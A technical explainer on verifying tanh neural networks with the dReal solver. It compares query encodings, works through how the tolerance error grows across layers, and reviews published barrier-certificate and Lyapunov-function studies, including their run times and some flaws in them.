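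dReal's documentation lists a class that converts each formula into Ibex's constraint format, but it does not state whether a subexpression that occurs 30 times remains one object or becomes 30 copies. A user can test this by timing the first pruning pass with two and then three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Adding the third layer should make the pass take about thirty times as long if dReal copies the subexpressions, and roughly twice as long if it shares them. Keeping a variable for each neuron avoids the problem, because the query then contains each neuron's formula only once.

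Copying a neuron does not loosen the first bounds on the output, because every copy evaluates to the same interval on a given box. It does affect the backward pass, because the solver narrows each copy independently, whereas it can combine all the constraints that the rest of the formula places on a single shared neuron. A large formula can also exhaust memory. In a test by Grundt and colleagues on plain sums of n terms, iSAT ran out of its 16 GB beyond n = 4,096, even after they had improved how it stored sums.

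### Stored bounds on neurons

The first round of pruning on the two-neuron query gives the same result in both encodings. As in the calculation by hand, the solver computes bounds on the output, uses the condition on the output to limit each neuron, and then uses those limits to narrow x.

If the neurons have their own variables, dReal stores the new intervals for h1 and h2 in the box. With substitution, the intervals are only intermediate results, and dReal recomputes them from x in the next round. The choice makes no difference for this network, since x alone determines both neurons.

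Keeping a variable for each neuron makes a very large difference when many inputs feed one neuron. Let h = tanh(x₁ + … + x₁₀), with every input in [−1, 1], and let the output be tanh(2h) − tanh(h). This is the earlier two-neuron network with h in place of x, so the output never exceeds 0.3003. The query again requires an output of at least 0.5. If h is a variable, it is the only one in the output constraint, and pruning empties its interval in three rounds, as it did for x. dReal therefore returns unsat without any splits.

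With h substituted away, the solver also finds in the first round that h must lie between −0.134 and 0.502, so the ten inputs must sum to between −0.135 and 0.552. This doesn't tighten the bounds on any single input, because the other nine can always compensate. The box stays the same and the solver drops the bounds on h, so the next round starts with no new information. dReal has to split the inputs instead. In the region that matters, it can discard a box only when the ten widths sum to roughly 1 or less, and covering that region takes billions of boxes.

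The example deliberately favours neuron variables by passing everything through one neuron. A smaller advantage remains whenever two conditions share a neuron, as in the query from *LyZNet*. Suppose h = tanh(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and one condition requires h ≥ 0.6 while another requires h ≤ 0.59. If h is a variable, its interval becomes empty immediately. After substitution, the first condition raises the lower bounds of x₁ and x₂ and the second lowers their upper bounds, but each round tightens these bounds by only about 0.015, so reaching a contradiction takes 43 rounds. dReal may well start splitting before then, because its pruning loop stops when a preset termination condition is met.

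Neuron variables also add work to pruning. With substitution, one call to Ibex propagates intervals forwards and backwards through the whole network. With neuron variables, this takes a separate call for each equation, and the order matters. If the solver handles the second layer before the first, it uses outdated first-layer intervals and needs another round to correct them. dReal's worklist option organises these repeated calls differently, and its polytope contractor handles several constraints together, which might catch contradictions between neurons that separate pruning misses. Both options are off by default.

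### How the tolerance adds up

dReal loosens every constraint by delta, including the equations that define the neurons. With neuron variables, a delta-sat answer may therefore describe a network in which every neuron is slightly wrong, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

Let e_k be the largest possible difference between a neuron variable in layer k and the true value of that neuron for the same input. The inputs themselves are exact, so e_0 = 0. For each neuron in layer k, add up the absolute values of its input weights, and call the largest such sum L_k. If the previous layer is off by at most e_(k−1), the weighted sum entering a neuron is off by at most L_k e_(k−1). Tanh has a slope of at most 1, so it does not enlarge this error. The loosened equation then adds up to delta of its own:

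e_k ≤ L_k e_(k−1) + delta.

With two hidden layers, L = 10 throughout and delta = 0.001, the first layer is off by at most 0.001 and the second by at most 10 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.011. The output condition can then be off by at most 10 × 0.011 + 0.001 = 0.111. Substitution leaves only one constraint to loosen, so the output condition can be off by at most 0.001. With four hidden layers, the bound when keeping neuron variables would be 11.1, more than the output's whole range in many networks. The bound is smaller for sigmoid networks because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. With two hidden layers, it drops from 0.111 to 0.036.

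For the two-neuron network, the output weights 1 and −1 give L = 2, and the total is 3 × delta. At the threshold of 0.301, keeping a variable for each neuron therefore lowers the delta needed to guarantee an unsat answer from about 0.0007 to about 0.00024.

None of this affects an unsat answer, because the true values of the neurons satisfy their equations exactly.

The bound of 0.111 follows from the definition of delta-sat, but dReal's stopping test is usually stricter. For an equation such as h = tanh(z), the solver computes the interval of h − tanh(z) over the box and compares its width with delta. This width is the sum of the widths of the intervals for h and tanh(z), so that sum must not exceed delta. For example, dReal's repository includes a sample query, sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with a tolerance of 0.001. In the box it returns, the intervals for z and sin(x) + cos(y) are each 0.00044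 wide, and their total of 0.00088 is just under the tolerance.

In that example, the interval for z also equals the range of sin(x) + cos(y). When every neuron's interval equals the range of its formula, errors do not accumulate. For any input in the box, the true first-layer values lie in the first-layer intervals, so the true second-layer values lie in theirs, and so on up to the output. The true output can then miss the condition by no more than delta, the same bound as after substitution. Errors can accumulate only when a neuron's interval is narrower than the range of its formula. This happens when the solver has split the interval or tightened it backwards, the operations that make neuron variables useful.

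The stopping test also affects how quickly dReal finds counterexamples. Changing the threshold to 0.2 makes the property false. In the box where x runs from 0.5 to 0.625, f(x) is at least tanh(1) − tanh(0.625), or 0.207, so the condition f(x) ≥ 0.2 holds everywhere. With the substituted encoding, dReal can stop immediately, and every point of the box is a real counterexample. With neuron variables, the equation for h1 is still far too wide to pass the stopping test, and the solver has to halve x about eight more times before it can report anything.

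Users can reduce the accumulated error by scaling the equations. In the example with L = 10, multiplying both sides of every first-layer equation by 100 and of every second-layer equation by 10 lowers their effective tolerances to delta/100 and delta/10. Each hidden layer then contributes one delta to the output error, and the total falls from 111 deltas to 3. However, the solver must produce narrower intervals before it can return delta-sat. With or without scaling, the right way to check a counterexample is to run the network on the input values from the returned box, because the neuron values in the box may not match those the network computes.

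### Keeping only some of the neurons

A query can also declare variables at some layer boundaries and substitute away everything in between. The options compare as follows for the network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, L = 10 and delta = 0.001.

| Neurons kept as variables | Variables | Tanh terms written out | Output condition off by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 930 | 0.001 |
| First hidden layer | 32 | 60 | 0.101 |
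| Second hidden layer | 32 | 930 | 0.011 |
| Both hidden layers | 62 | 60 | 0.111 |

Keeping variables for the first layer removes all the copies, but its errors pass through two more sets of weights. Keeping them for the second layer instead gives a tolerance about ten times better but saves no tanh terms, because each of the 30 equations still contains the entire first layer. Scaling makes the first layer more attractive, because multiplying its equations by 100 reduces the bound from 0.101 to 0.002.

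The best place for a boundary is a narrow point in the network, where a few variables separate two large expressions. In the ten-input example, one variable was enough to avoid splitting. A controller's output is another natural place. If a steering command u occurs in several terms of a car's equations of motion, declaring u as a variable replaces several copies of the network with one.

The variables can also stand for each neuron's weighted sum before tanh is applied. The worst-case tolerance is the same, but a saturated neuron then passes on only a small part of the error. At z = 4, an error of 0.001 in z changes the neuron's output by about a millionth. However, weighted sums have wider intervals. With L = 10 they can span 20 units or more, so the widest-first rule will tend to split them before the inputs.

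Another option is a redundant query that declares the neuron variables with their equations and states the output condition twice, once in terms of the last layer's variables and once fully substituted. Any real counterexample satisfies both versions, so an unsat result is still a proof. The neurons keep their stored bounds, and the substituted version limits the error in the output condition to delta. However, the formula is larger and has the full 62 variables.

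Choosing such variables automatically is an established problem in interval analysis. *Adaptive use of extended systems for the efficient verified solution* (Just, 2013) studies systems of nonlinear equations extended with variables for suitable subterms, and methods for controlling when a branch-and-bound solver uses the extended systems. A dReal user has to choose the variables by hand.

### What the published studies used

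The main studies that apply dReal to tanh networks substitute the neuron variables away, at least in their published formulas. Chang and colleagues define their query as a formula over the system's state alone, and their worked example writes tanh and its derivative in terms of the state. Tuncali and colleagues define the network with a symbol for every neuron, but then compose the controller with the car's equations of motion and query dReal only about the state. The conditions in *LyZNet* also range over the state, and the tool builds its expressions with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. None of the three papers includes the input that dReal received, so their programs could have introduced extra variables.

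Substitution suits these problems. The car controller has two inputs and one hidden layer, so substitution doesn't duplicate any neuron's expression. The largest version has 1,000 hidden neurons and an output neuron that also applies tanh, so giving each neuron a variable would have increased the number of variables from two to 1,003. Chang and colleagues ran dReal with a delta of 0.01 during training. With neuron variables, that delta could allow an error of up to 1.11 at the output of a network with two hidden layers and L = 10, and many of the counterexamples fed back into training could be spurious.

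None of these studies compares the two encodings, so their run times cannot show how much faster or slower substitution made the solver. Grundt and colleagues did run a comparison, but they varied the formula for the sigmoid and used a different solver. A fair test in dReal would run both encodings on the same networks and regions, with the same tolerance at the output. With two hidden layers and L = 10, unscaled neuron equations would need a delta of about 0.000009 to guarantee what the substituted encoding guarantees at 0.001.

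## A scaling experiment with 10 to 1,000 tanh neurons

A query about the car controller has only two variables, whether the network has ten hidden neurons or a thousand, because the neuron variables are eliminated by substitution. Tuncali and colleagues used this to test how network width affects dReal. They built controllers of twelve sizes, each with one hidden layer, and tried to prove for each that the car stays near its path forever.

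### The car and its certificate

The car drives at a constant speed V and should follow a straight line. Its state consists of a distance error d, which measures how far it is from the line, and an angle error θ between the line's direction and its own. The network reads both errors and returns a turn rate h(d, θ). After simplification, the equations of motion are

rate of change of d = V sin θ,

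rate of change of θ = −h(d, θ).

All neurons, including the output neuron, apply tanh. A network with N hidden neurons has 4N + 1 weights and biases, so the networks range from 41 to 4,001 parameters. Tuncali and colleagues chose the parameters with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that repeatedly samples new candidates around the best ones so far.

The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ between −π/16 and π/16. A state is unsafe if d is beyond 5 in either direction or θ is beyond a limit just under π/2. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is zero or less at every initial state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing along the car's motion wherever it equals zero. To become unsafe, the car would have to cross B = 0, which it cannot do because B is decreasing there. This holds for all future time, but only for the modelled car on a straight path,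 although the controllers trained on a path with bends.

Tuncali and colleagues set B = W − ℓ, where ℓ is a positive constant and W is quadratic:

W = pd² + 2qdθ + rθ².

To find p, q and r, they simulate the car from random starting states. At each simulated state, d and θ are known numbers, so the requirements that W be positive and decreasing become linear constraints on the three coefficients. They then solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, to get a candidate W. If dReal finds a counterexample, they simulate the car from that state, add the resulting constraints and solve the linear program again.

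Once a candidate passes, they pick ℓ so that the ellipse W = ℓ encloses the initial rectangle and avoids the unsafe states. Two more dReal queries, neither containing the network, confirm this choice.

### The network enters the query once

The main query asks whether W ever fails to decrease. It states that there is a point (d, θ) in the safe rectangle, outside the initial one, with

(2pd + 2qθ) V sin θ − (2qd + 2rθ) h(d, θ) ≥ −10^−6.

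The left side is the Lie derivative of W, in which the network's output h appears once, multiplied by a linear term. Only W is differentiated, and its derivatives are the two linear factors, so the query contains no derivative of the network. With h written out, the query has N + 1 tanh terms, or 1,001 for the widest controller. When the barrier function is itself a network, the query also contains that network's gradient. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two such tanh networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and timed out on a third.

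Excluding the initial rectangle from the query removes the equilibrium at the origin, where no W can decrease. This doesn't weaken the proof, because a barrier certificate only needs W to decrease on one ellipse, which lies outside the rectangle. The query is stricter than necessary, since it requires W to decrease throughout the surrounding region.

The margin of 10^−6 is a thousandth of dReal's default delta, 0.001. With that delta, dReal is guaranteed to answer unsat only if W falls at a rate of more than about 0.001 everywhere. Tuncali and colleagues do not report the delta they used.

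A single-neuron controller is small enough to check by hand. Let V = 1 and h = tanh(d + 3θ), and take W = d² + 2dθ + 3θ². The Lie derivative is

2(d + θ) sin θ − 2(d + 3θ) tanh(d + 3θ).

Outside the initial rectangle this never rises above about −0.134, so the query is unsat. W is at most 1.51 on the initial rectangle, so the ellipse W = 2 encloses the rectangle. The ellipse extends to 1.73 in d and 1 in θ, well inside the safe limits. W − 2 is therefore a barrier certificate, and the car is safe.

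### Run times

For each size, Tuncali and colleagues averaged 30 runs, each with a different random seed for the initial simulations. Each check in this table is one dReal query about whether W decreases.

| Hidden neurons | Checks per run | Seconds per check | Total seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 49 |
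| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

Up to 100 neurons, the time per check shows no trend. It rises by a factor of about 90 at 300 neurons, stays near that level at 500, and drops to 19.1 seconds at 700. The total times don't reflect dReal's speed well because they include the simulations and other steps. At 100 neurons the checks took only about 7 of the 35 seconds, but at 300 neurons they took roughly 650 of the 746.

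The rows for 90, 700 and 1,000 neurons are the most informative about proofs. Their average of 1.0 checks means at most one of the 30 runs in each row needed a second candidate, so nearly every check ended in unsat. In the other nine rows, the average mixes proofs with counterexamples, which dReal can find without searching the whole region.

### Why 300 neurons took longer than 1,000

*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) gives pseudocode for branch and prune in which the solver processes one box at a time. The run time is therefore the number of boxes multiplied by the average time per box.

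The time per box should grow roughly in proportion to width, because each pass has to evaluate every neuron. With the same number of boxes, a check at 700 neurons would take a little over twice as long as one at 300. It was instead twenty times as fast, which implies that the 300-neuron query needed about 46 times as many boxes. In two dimensions, boxes only have to be about seven times narrower in each direction to produce that difference.

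The number of boxes need not grow with the number of neurons. Replacing each hidden neuron of a 100-neuron controller with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original output weight, gives a 1,000-neuron network that computes the same function. Its interval bounds are also the same on every box, so dReal processes the same boxes with at most ten times the arithmetic.

Two badly chosen neurons can make the property harder to prove than those 900 copies do. For example, one neuron could add tanh(10d) to the output neuron's weighted sum and another could subtract tanh(10.1d). The two terms never differ by more than 0.005, so the steering barely changes. But on a box where d runs from −0.1 to 0.1, interval arithmetic can only place their difference between −1.53 and 1.53, so dReal has to split d much more finely to prove the same property.

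The steepness of the individual neurons and how much they cancel therefore matter, along with the steepness of their sum. Training did little to control these properties. The objective that CMA-ES minimised penalises a squared angle error a thousand times as heavily as a squared turn rate, so sharp steering adds little to the objective, which also has no term for the size of the weights. For the ten-neuron controller, the search ran for at most 50 iterations of 152 candidates each, or 7,600 candidates in total. If the same limit applied to the widest controller, the search tried fewer than two candidates per parameter, and the controller's steepness may be due more to its random starting point than to its size.

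The choice of candidate W also affects the dReal check, even for the same network. In the single-neuron example, changing the last coefficient of W from 3 to 6.8 still gives a valid certificate with ℓ = 2, but the slowest decrease outside the initial rectangle drops from 0.134 to about 0.0074. Near the point of slowest decrease, dReal may need boxes up to 18 times narrower. With a coefficient of 7, the candidate fails because W increases at a rate of 0.013 at d = −0.87 and θ = 0.2. The linear program uses only simulated states, so different seeds can produce candidates anywhere in this range.

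The 30 runs per row measure only this second kind of variation. Tuncali and colleagues say the versions of their system differ in the number of neurons, and the seeds change only the initial simulations. So they seem to have trained one network per size, or 12 in total. The two slow rows could reflect unlucky training runs. Checking several networks of each width with a fixed W would have shown whether 300-neuron networks are generally hard to check or only that one was.

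The averages also don't show how the slow checks were distributed. An average of 379.8 seconds could mean that every run was slow, or that 29 runs took 5 seconds per check and one took about 11,000. Tuncali and colleagues give no medians or ranges. They call the poor performance occasional and attribute it to the heuristics in dReal's branch-and-prune algorithm.

### Depth, more inputs and harder tasks

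The experiment shows that dReal can check some networks with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,000 tanh neurons. At that size, it took under a minute per check.

The experiment gives no evidence about depth, but there is reason to expect deeper networks to be harder. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's weighted sum contains d once and θ once, so interval arithmetic bounds every neuron exactly. Overestimation begins only when the output neuron adds up the hidden neurons' outputs. In a deeper network, the sums in the second hidden layer are already overestimated, and each further layer adds more overestimation.

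Adding inputs would change these results the most. With ten inputs, the factor of 46 between the 300-neuron and 700-neuron queries would become about 200 million, and a network that was only slow to check in this experiment would become impractical to check. The task was also easy, since the car moved at constant speed along a straight line and the first quadratic W tried was often correct.

Tuncali and colleagues describe the work as a first attempt and list better scalability as future work. They warn that they had not applied it to real-world designs and so had not encountered the scaling problems those would bring. They also expect controllers with internal memory to make the queries more complex.

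Two of them, Deshmukh and Kapinski, extended the method with colleagues in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees* (2020). They kept the car and its initial and unsafe sets, but fixed the barrier function in advance and retrained the network until dReal accepted it. Their query is narrower because it checks the Lie derivative only where B = 0. They report 7.6 seconds of dReal time for a tanh network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, 8.7 seconds for two layers of five, and 13.4 seconds for three layers of five. The last network went through four rounds of training instead of two, so the extra time may not be due to depth, and 15 neurons are too few to show whether depth matters.

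The number of state variables had a clearer effect. For a bicycle model with three state variables and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, Deshmukh and colleagues report 699 seconds of dReal time and 35 rounds. If their figures are totals over all rounds, an average check took about 4 seconds for the car and 20 for the bicycle. They could not verify a controller for a model of a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables. They describe the method's complexity as exponential in the number of state variables and identify dReal as the bottleneck.

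## Tanh networks certified as Lyapunov functions

In the car experiment, the network only steered the car, and the proof used a quadratic function. A network can also serve as the Lyapunov function itself. Training must then produce a function that satisfies two inequalities at every state in a region, which is stricter than requiring a small average error.

### The train-and-check loop

Nobody knows in advance what value a Lyapunov function V should take at a given state, so there are no labelled examples to learn from. Chang and colleagues penalise violations instead. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, is

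average over sampled states of [max(0, −V) + max(0, Lie derivative of V)] + V(0)².

A sampled state adds nothing to the loss if V is positive and not rising there. Gradient descent adjusts V and the controller's gains together. V starts from random weights. The controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for a system's linear approximation, because good controllers are hard to reach from random gains.

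A loss of zero shows only that the Lyapunov conditions hold at the sampled states, so dReal then searches the whole region for a violation. If it returns a state, training resumes with that state added to the samples. If it returns unsat, the conditions are proved for the whole region and the loop ends. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) traces this pairing of a learner and a verifier to earlier work that used polynomial candidates.

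The loop may also never end. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, acknowledge that their version does not always find a valid function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that counterexamples accumulate when training starts from a poor controller. Training on counterexamples alone failed every time on a cart balancing a pole and on a flying quadrotor, so they had to shape V and the controller in a separate first stage. They found their counterexamples by gradient search, but the difficulty lies in the learner and would be the same with dReal.

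After an unsat answer, the proven region of attraction is only a sublevel set of V, the states where V is at most some constant, that lies entirely inside the checked region. No motion can leave this set, just as none can leave the car's ellipse. Elsewhere in the checked region, V may fall along a motion that still leaves the region, and nothing is known about V outside it. Chang and colleagues therefore add an optional term to the loss that controls how fast V grows with distance, which enlarges the largest sublevel set that fits inside the region.

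### Why the equilibrium needs separate treatment

The query has to exclude a region around the equilibrium, not just the equilibrium, where the Lie derivative is zero. For a good V, the Lie derivative near the equilibrium is roughly −k|x|², where |x| is the distance from the equilibrium and k is a positive constant. dReal may count any value above −delta as a violation, and that includes every state within √(delta/k) of the equilibrium. With k = 1 and delta = 0.01, this radius is 0.1. Halving the radius requires dividing delta by four.

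Another problem, which no delta can fix, is that training brings the lowest point of V close to the equilibrium but not exactly onto it. The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* prints the weights that Chang and colleagues found for a pendulum balanced upright, and the lowest point of that network is about 0.01 radians from upright. At an angle of −0.005 and an angular velocity of 0.0165, V rises at about 0.00006 per second, a real violation that an exact solver would also report.

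V(0) should also be zero, but the printed weights give 0.21. This is mostly harmless, because the proof that trajectories approach the equilibrium relies on V decreasing, and subtracting a constant from V does not change its rate of decrease.

If the check excludes a ball, a motion that enters the ball might leave it at a higher value of V than it had on entering. Li and colleagues avoid this by excluding a sublevel set instead. If V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and no motion escapes through the edge of the region, then every motion that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. In their formally verified examples, the excluded set was less than 0.1% of the region of attraction. The method proves convergence to a small set around the equilibrium, but not to the equilibrium itself.

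### Networks with four to six hidden neurons

Chang and colleagues report how long dReal took on four systems. Each V is a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and a tanh output neuron. According to the appendix, the networks for the pendulum and for a car following a circular path each take two state variables and have six hidden neurons. The network for a hovering ducted fan takes six state variables and has six hidden neurons, and the network for a two-link balancing robot takes four state variables and has four hidden neurons.

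The dReal times were 0.6 for the pendulum, 0.2 for the car, 50.84 for the fan and 458.27 for the robot. The paper gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds. They appear to be totals for the whole procedure. Training took far longer, from 25.5 for the pendulum to 6,000 for the robot, and dReal never took more than about 7% of the total time.

The robot took nine times as long as the fan, although it has fewer state variables and a smaller network. The likely reason is the equations of motion, which make up most of the query when the networks are this small. The fan's equations contain only the sine and cosine of one angle, while the robot's accelerations come from inverting a matrix that depends on the joint angles.

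For these two harder systems, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The paper does not give the size of the relaxation. If it allowed V to rise slightly, an unsat answer no longer proves stability, so the times of 50.84 and 458.27 may be for verifying a weaker claim than the other two times.

The size of the excluded ball is also unclear. The query requires the sum of the squared state variables to be at least a constant ε, which makes the radius √ε, but in the pseudocode ε itself is the radius. During training ε was 0.25. If the radius is √ε, the ball had a radius of 0.5 and covered the whole region certified for the robot, so dReal would have had almost nothing to search. The certificates rest on the final checks, which used a smaller ε of 0.04 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the others.

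Chang and colleagues advise keeping delta much smaller than ε to avoid spurious counterexamples, but their delta was 0.01, equal to the final ε for three of the systems. Loosening the constraint "the sum of squares is at least 0.01" by 0.01 gives "at least 0", which the equilibrium satisfies. dReal could then have returned delta-sat for any V, unless they lowered delta for the final checks.

For the pendulum, V was valid up to a distance of 6. Sum-of-squares optimisation, the usual alternative, gave a polynomial Lyapunov function valid within an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The pendulum was the only system whose sum-of-squares function passed dReal's check. Across the examples, Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the LQR controller.

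### A controller that moves the equilibrium

Li and colleagues object that the path-following result is unsound because the controller does not hold the car at the supposed equilibrium. They state this objection in general terms in their main text, but in their appendix they limit it to this system and accept the pendulum result.

It can be checked by hand. The car drives at speed v around a circle of radius 1, with distance error d and angle error θ. If L is its wheelbase and u its steering angle, θ changes at the rate

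(v/L) tan u − v cos θ/(1 − d).

The printed controller is u = −0.8471d − 1.6414θ. When the errors d and θ are both zero, u is also zero, so the car drives straight off the circle and θ changes at the rate −v. Staying on the circle would require a constant steering angle with tan u = L, but the controller has no constant term.

If L is 1, the true equilibrium lies at d = −0.645 and θ = 0, where tan u and 1/(1 − d) are both 0.608. This point is inside the region of radius 0.8 where V is supposed to be valid. The Lie derivative of any function is zero at an equilibrium, so the query has a solution there and dReal could not correctly return unsat. The equilibrium falls outside the checked region only if L is above about 1.45 or below about 0.09. The paper and its appendix do not give L, and the program may have used different equations from the printed ones.

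As printed, the ducted fan model has the same defect. When all six state variables are zero, both control inputs are zero, so the fan accelerates downwards at 0.28, the model's value for gravity. This may be only notational, if the second input means thrust beyond what hovering requires.

Li and colleagues point to an open issue on the project's GitHub page that reports the path-following error. Chang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Li and colleagues found the same mistake in networks released with a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab. One of these networks applied an input of 0.3733 to a system that needed zero input to stay at rest.

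The error is in the formula given to dReal, not in the solver. Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the system is at rest at the origin, but the query does not check this. Evaluating the equations of motion at the origin before running dReal would catch the mistake.

### When a second network stands in for the physics

Zhou and colleagues apply the loop to systems whose equations are unknown. One network learns the dynamics from samples, and a second serves as the Lyapunov function. Both have a single hidden layer. In all three examples, the Lyapunov network had six hidden neurons, the dynamics network had between 100 and 200, and delta was 0.01.

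dReal sees only the learned dynamics, so the proof needs a margin for the difference between the learned and the real system. Zhou and colleagues bound this difference with the following quantities:

- d, the largest distance from any state and input to the nearest sample
- α, the largest error of the learned dynamics at a sample
- K_f and K_φ, limits on how fast the real and the learned dynamics can change per unit of distance

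Moving from an arbitrary point to the nearest sample changes the real dynamics by at most K_f d and the learned dynamics by at most K_φ d. At the sample, the two differ by at most α, so the error at the original point is at most (K_f + K_φ)d + α.

The Lie derivative multiplies this error by the gradient of V, so if the gradient's norm is at most M, the Lie derivatives for the two systems differ by at most M times the error. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose a β larger than that product and use dReal to check whether the Lie derivative for the learned system is ever at least −β. If dReal returns unsat, V also decreases along the motion of the real system.

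For a vehicle following a circle, the values were K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, d = 0.0001, α = 0.007 and M = 4.43. The error is then at most 0.0223, and multiplying by M gives 0.099, just under the chosen β of 0.1. For the pendulum, K_φ was 634 while K_f was only 33, and the K_φ term makes up over 80% of the error bound. A learned network can be accurate at every sample and still require a large margin, because the method has to allow for steep changes between samples.

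The weak point is d, because placing a sample within 0.0001 of every point would take at least five trillion samples. The vehicle's states and inputs fill a volume of about 20, and a ball of radius 0.0001 has a volume of about 4 × 10^−12. Zhou and colleagues describe sampling uniformly over states and inputs but do not give the number of samples for this example. They knew the true equations for all three examples, and they also tested V on those equations and found it valid.

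They avoid the problem that Li and colleagues raised by giving the controller an untrained constant term, chosen to keep the origin at rest. They assume that the excluded ball lies within a region where a quadratic function already proves stability, but dReal does not check this assumption. They do not report solver times.

### A proof that includes the equilibrium

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, replace the assumption with a proof. They split the equations of motion into a linear part and a remainder, dx/dt = Ax + g(x), and use a quadratic function xᵀPx, where P solves PA + AᵀP = −Q for a chosen positive definite matrix Q. This function falls if

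2xᵀP g(x) ≤ r|x|²,

where r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Both sides are zero at the equilibrium, so dReal returns a spurious counterexample nearby.

The mean value theorem turns the condition into one that holds with room to spare. The remainder and its matrix of derivatives Dg are both zero at the equilibrium, so g(x) is the average of Dg along the line from 0 to x, multiplied by x. The factor |x|² then cancels, and it is enough to prove

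2‖P Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

throughout an ellipsoid around the equilibrium. At the equilibrium the left side is 0 and the right side is r, so delta does no harm.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows the new condition's advantage and drawback. Solutions that start between −1 and 1 return to 0. With Q = 1, P is 1/2 and r is just under 1. The original condition is x⁴ ≤ r x², and with the default delta, dReal may report any x within about 0.03 of zero as a violation. The new condition, 3x² ≤ r, avoids this problem, but it holds only up to |x| = 0.577, while the original holds almost to 1.

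For a pendulum with a linear controller, a common benchmark, dReal proved the new condition for all states within a millisecond. The left side of the condition never exceeds 0.975, which is below r = 0.9999, so the pendulum is stable from every starting state. The same calculation for the pendulum and learned controller of Chang and colleagues gives at most 0.224, below the limit of 1, so a quadratic function certifies that system everywhere. The pendulum is therefore evidence that dReal can check a small network, but not that certifying the pendulum requires a network.

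### Two hidden layers of 30 neurons

Networks become useful farther from the equilibrium, where a quadratic Lyapunov function no longer works. Liu and colleagues train a network W to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation, a differential equation. The solution is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the domain of attraction, the set of all states that return to the equilibrium. For dx/dt = −x + x³, one solution is W = x², which reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1.

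dReal comes in only after training, and no counterexamples go back to the network. It proves that W falls wherever it lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, that the set W ≤ c₁ fits inside the ellipsoid already certified around the equilibrium, and that the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the search region. Every motion that starts with W ≤ c₂ then reaches the ellipsoid and from there the equilibrium. In the one-variable example, the ellipsoid is the interval where x² is at most about 1/3, so c₁ can be about 1/3 and c₂ any level below 1.

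When a check fails, the program tries a smaller set instead of retraining the network. It finds the levels by bisection, so a reported time covers many queries. Levels close to 1 are the hardest, because W falls more slowly near the edge of the domain. In the example, W falls at a rate of 2W(1 − W). This rate is 0.18 at W = 0.9 but about 0.001 at W = 0.9995, which is as small as dReal's default delta.

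For real networks, the largest verified level is below 1 because they only approximate the solution. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, it was 0.898 and 0.640 at two stiffness settings. The certified sets covered 95.6% and 85.1% of the true domain, compared with 94.2% and 70.9% for a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six. For a model of two electrical generators, the network covered 82.5% and the polynomial 18.5%. That model contains a sine, which the sum-of-squares method had to replace with a Taylor polynomial.

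All of these networks had two hidden layers of 30 tanh neurons. Liu and colleagues chose this size so that dReal could verify the networks. In their experience, two layers of up to 30 neurons or three of up to 10 balance well what a network can represent against what dReal can verify. Verification took 442 and 973 seconds for the oscillator and 3,375 seconds for the generators, on a four-core 2020 laptop. The paper on their tool *LyZNet* gives a typical range of 200 to 2,000 seconds, but its table includes the 3,375 seconds for the generators.

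Fossil, a tool published by Abate, Ahmed and colleagues in 2021, runs the train-and-check loop with either dReal or Z3 as the solver. Z3 is exact but handles only polynomials, so tanh candidates need dReal. Liu and colleagues tested the later version, Fossil 2.0, on the Van der Pol oscillator, where it certified a smaller region than their own tool obtained from a quadratic function. They attribute the difference to the training target, since Zubov's equation, which the other tools do not use, describes the whole domain.

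### Ten and twenty state variables

The hardest query for dReal in these papers checks the mean-value condition for a quadratic function of ten variables and involves no neural network. dReal took a fraction of a second when the variables ranged from −1 to 1 and 4.30 seconds for −4 to 4, but it timed out after twelve hours for −10 to 10.

The larger volume is only part of the explanation. The system's nonlinear terms are four squares multiplied by 0.1, and a hand calculation shows that the condition holds as long as x₁, x₂, x₇ and x₉ all stay below about 5 in absolute value. The condition holds throughout the two smaller boxes, with a margin of at least 0.2. The largest box contains states where it fails, so the bisection has to locate the boundary, and dReal has to handle ten-dimensional queries that are almost but not quite satisfiable.

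Liu and colleagues made the problem easy by splitting the system into five linear subsystems with two variables each, coupled by the squared terms. They certified it on the largest box in 2.07 seconds. With ten single-variable subsystems, certification took 23.40 seconds and covered the box from −5 to 5 in every variable, which matches the limit found by hand.

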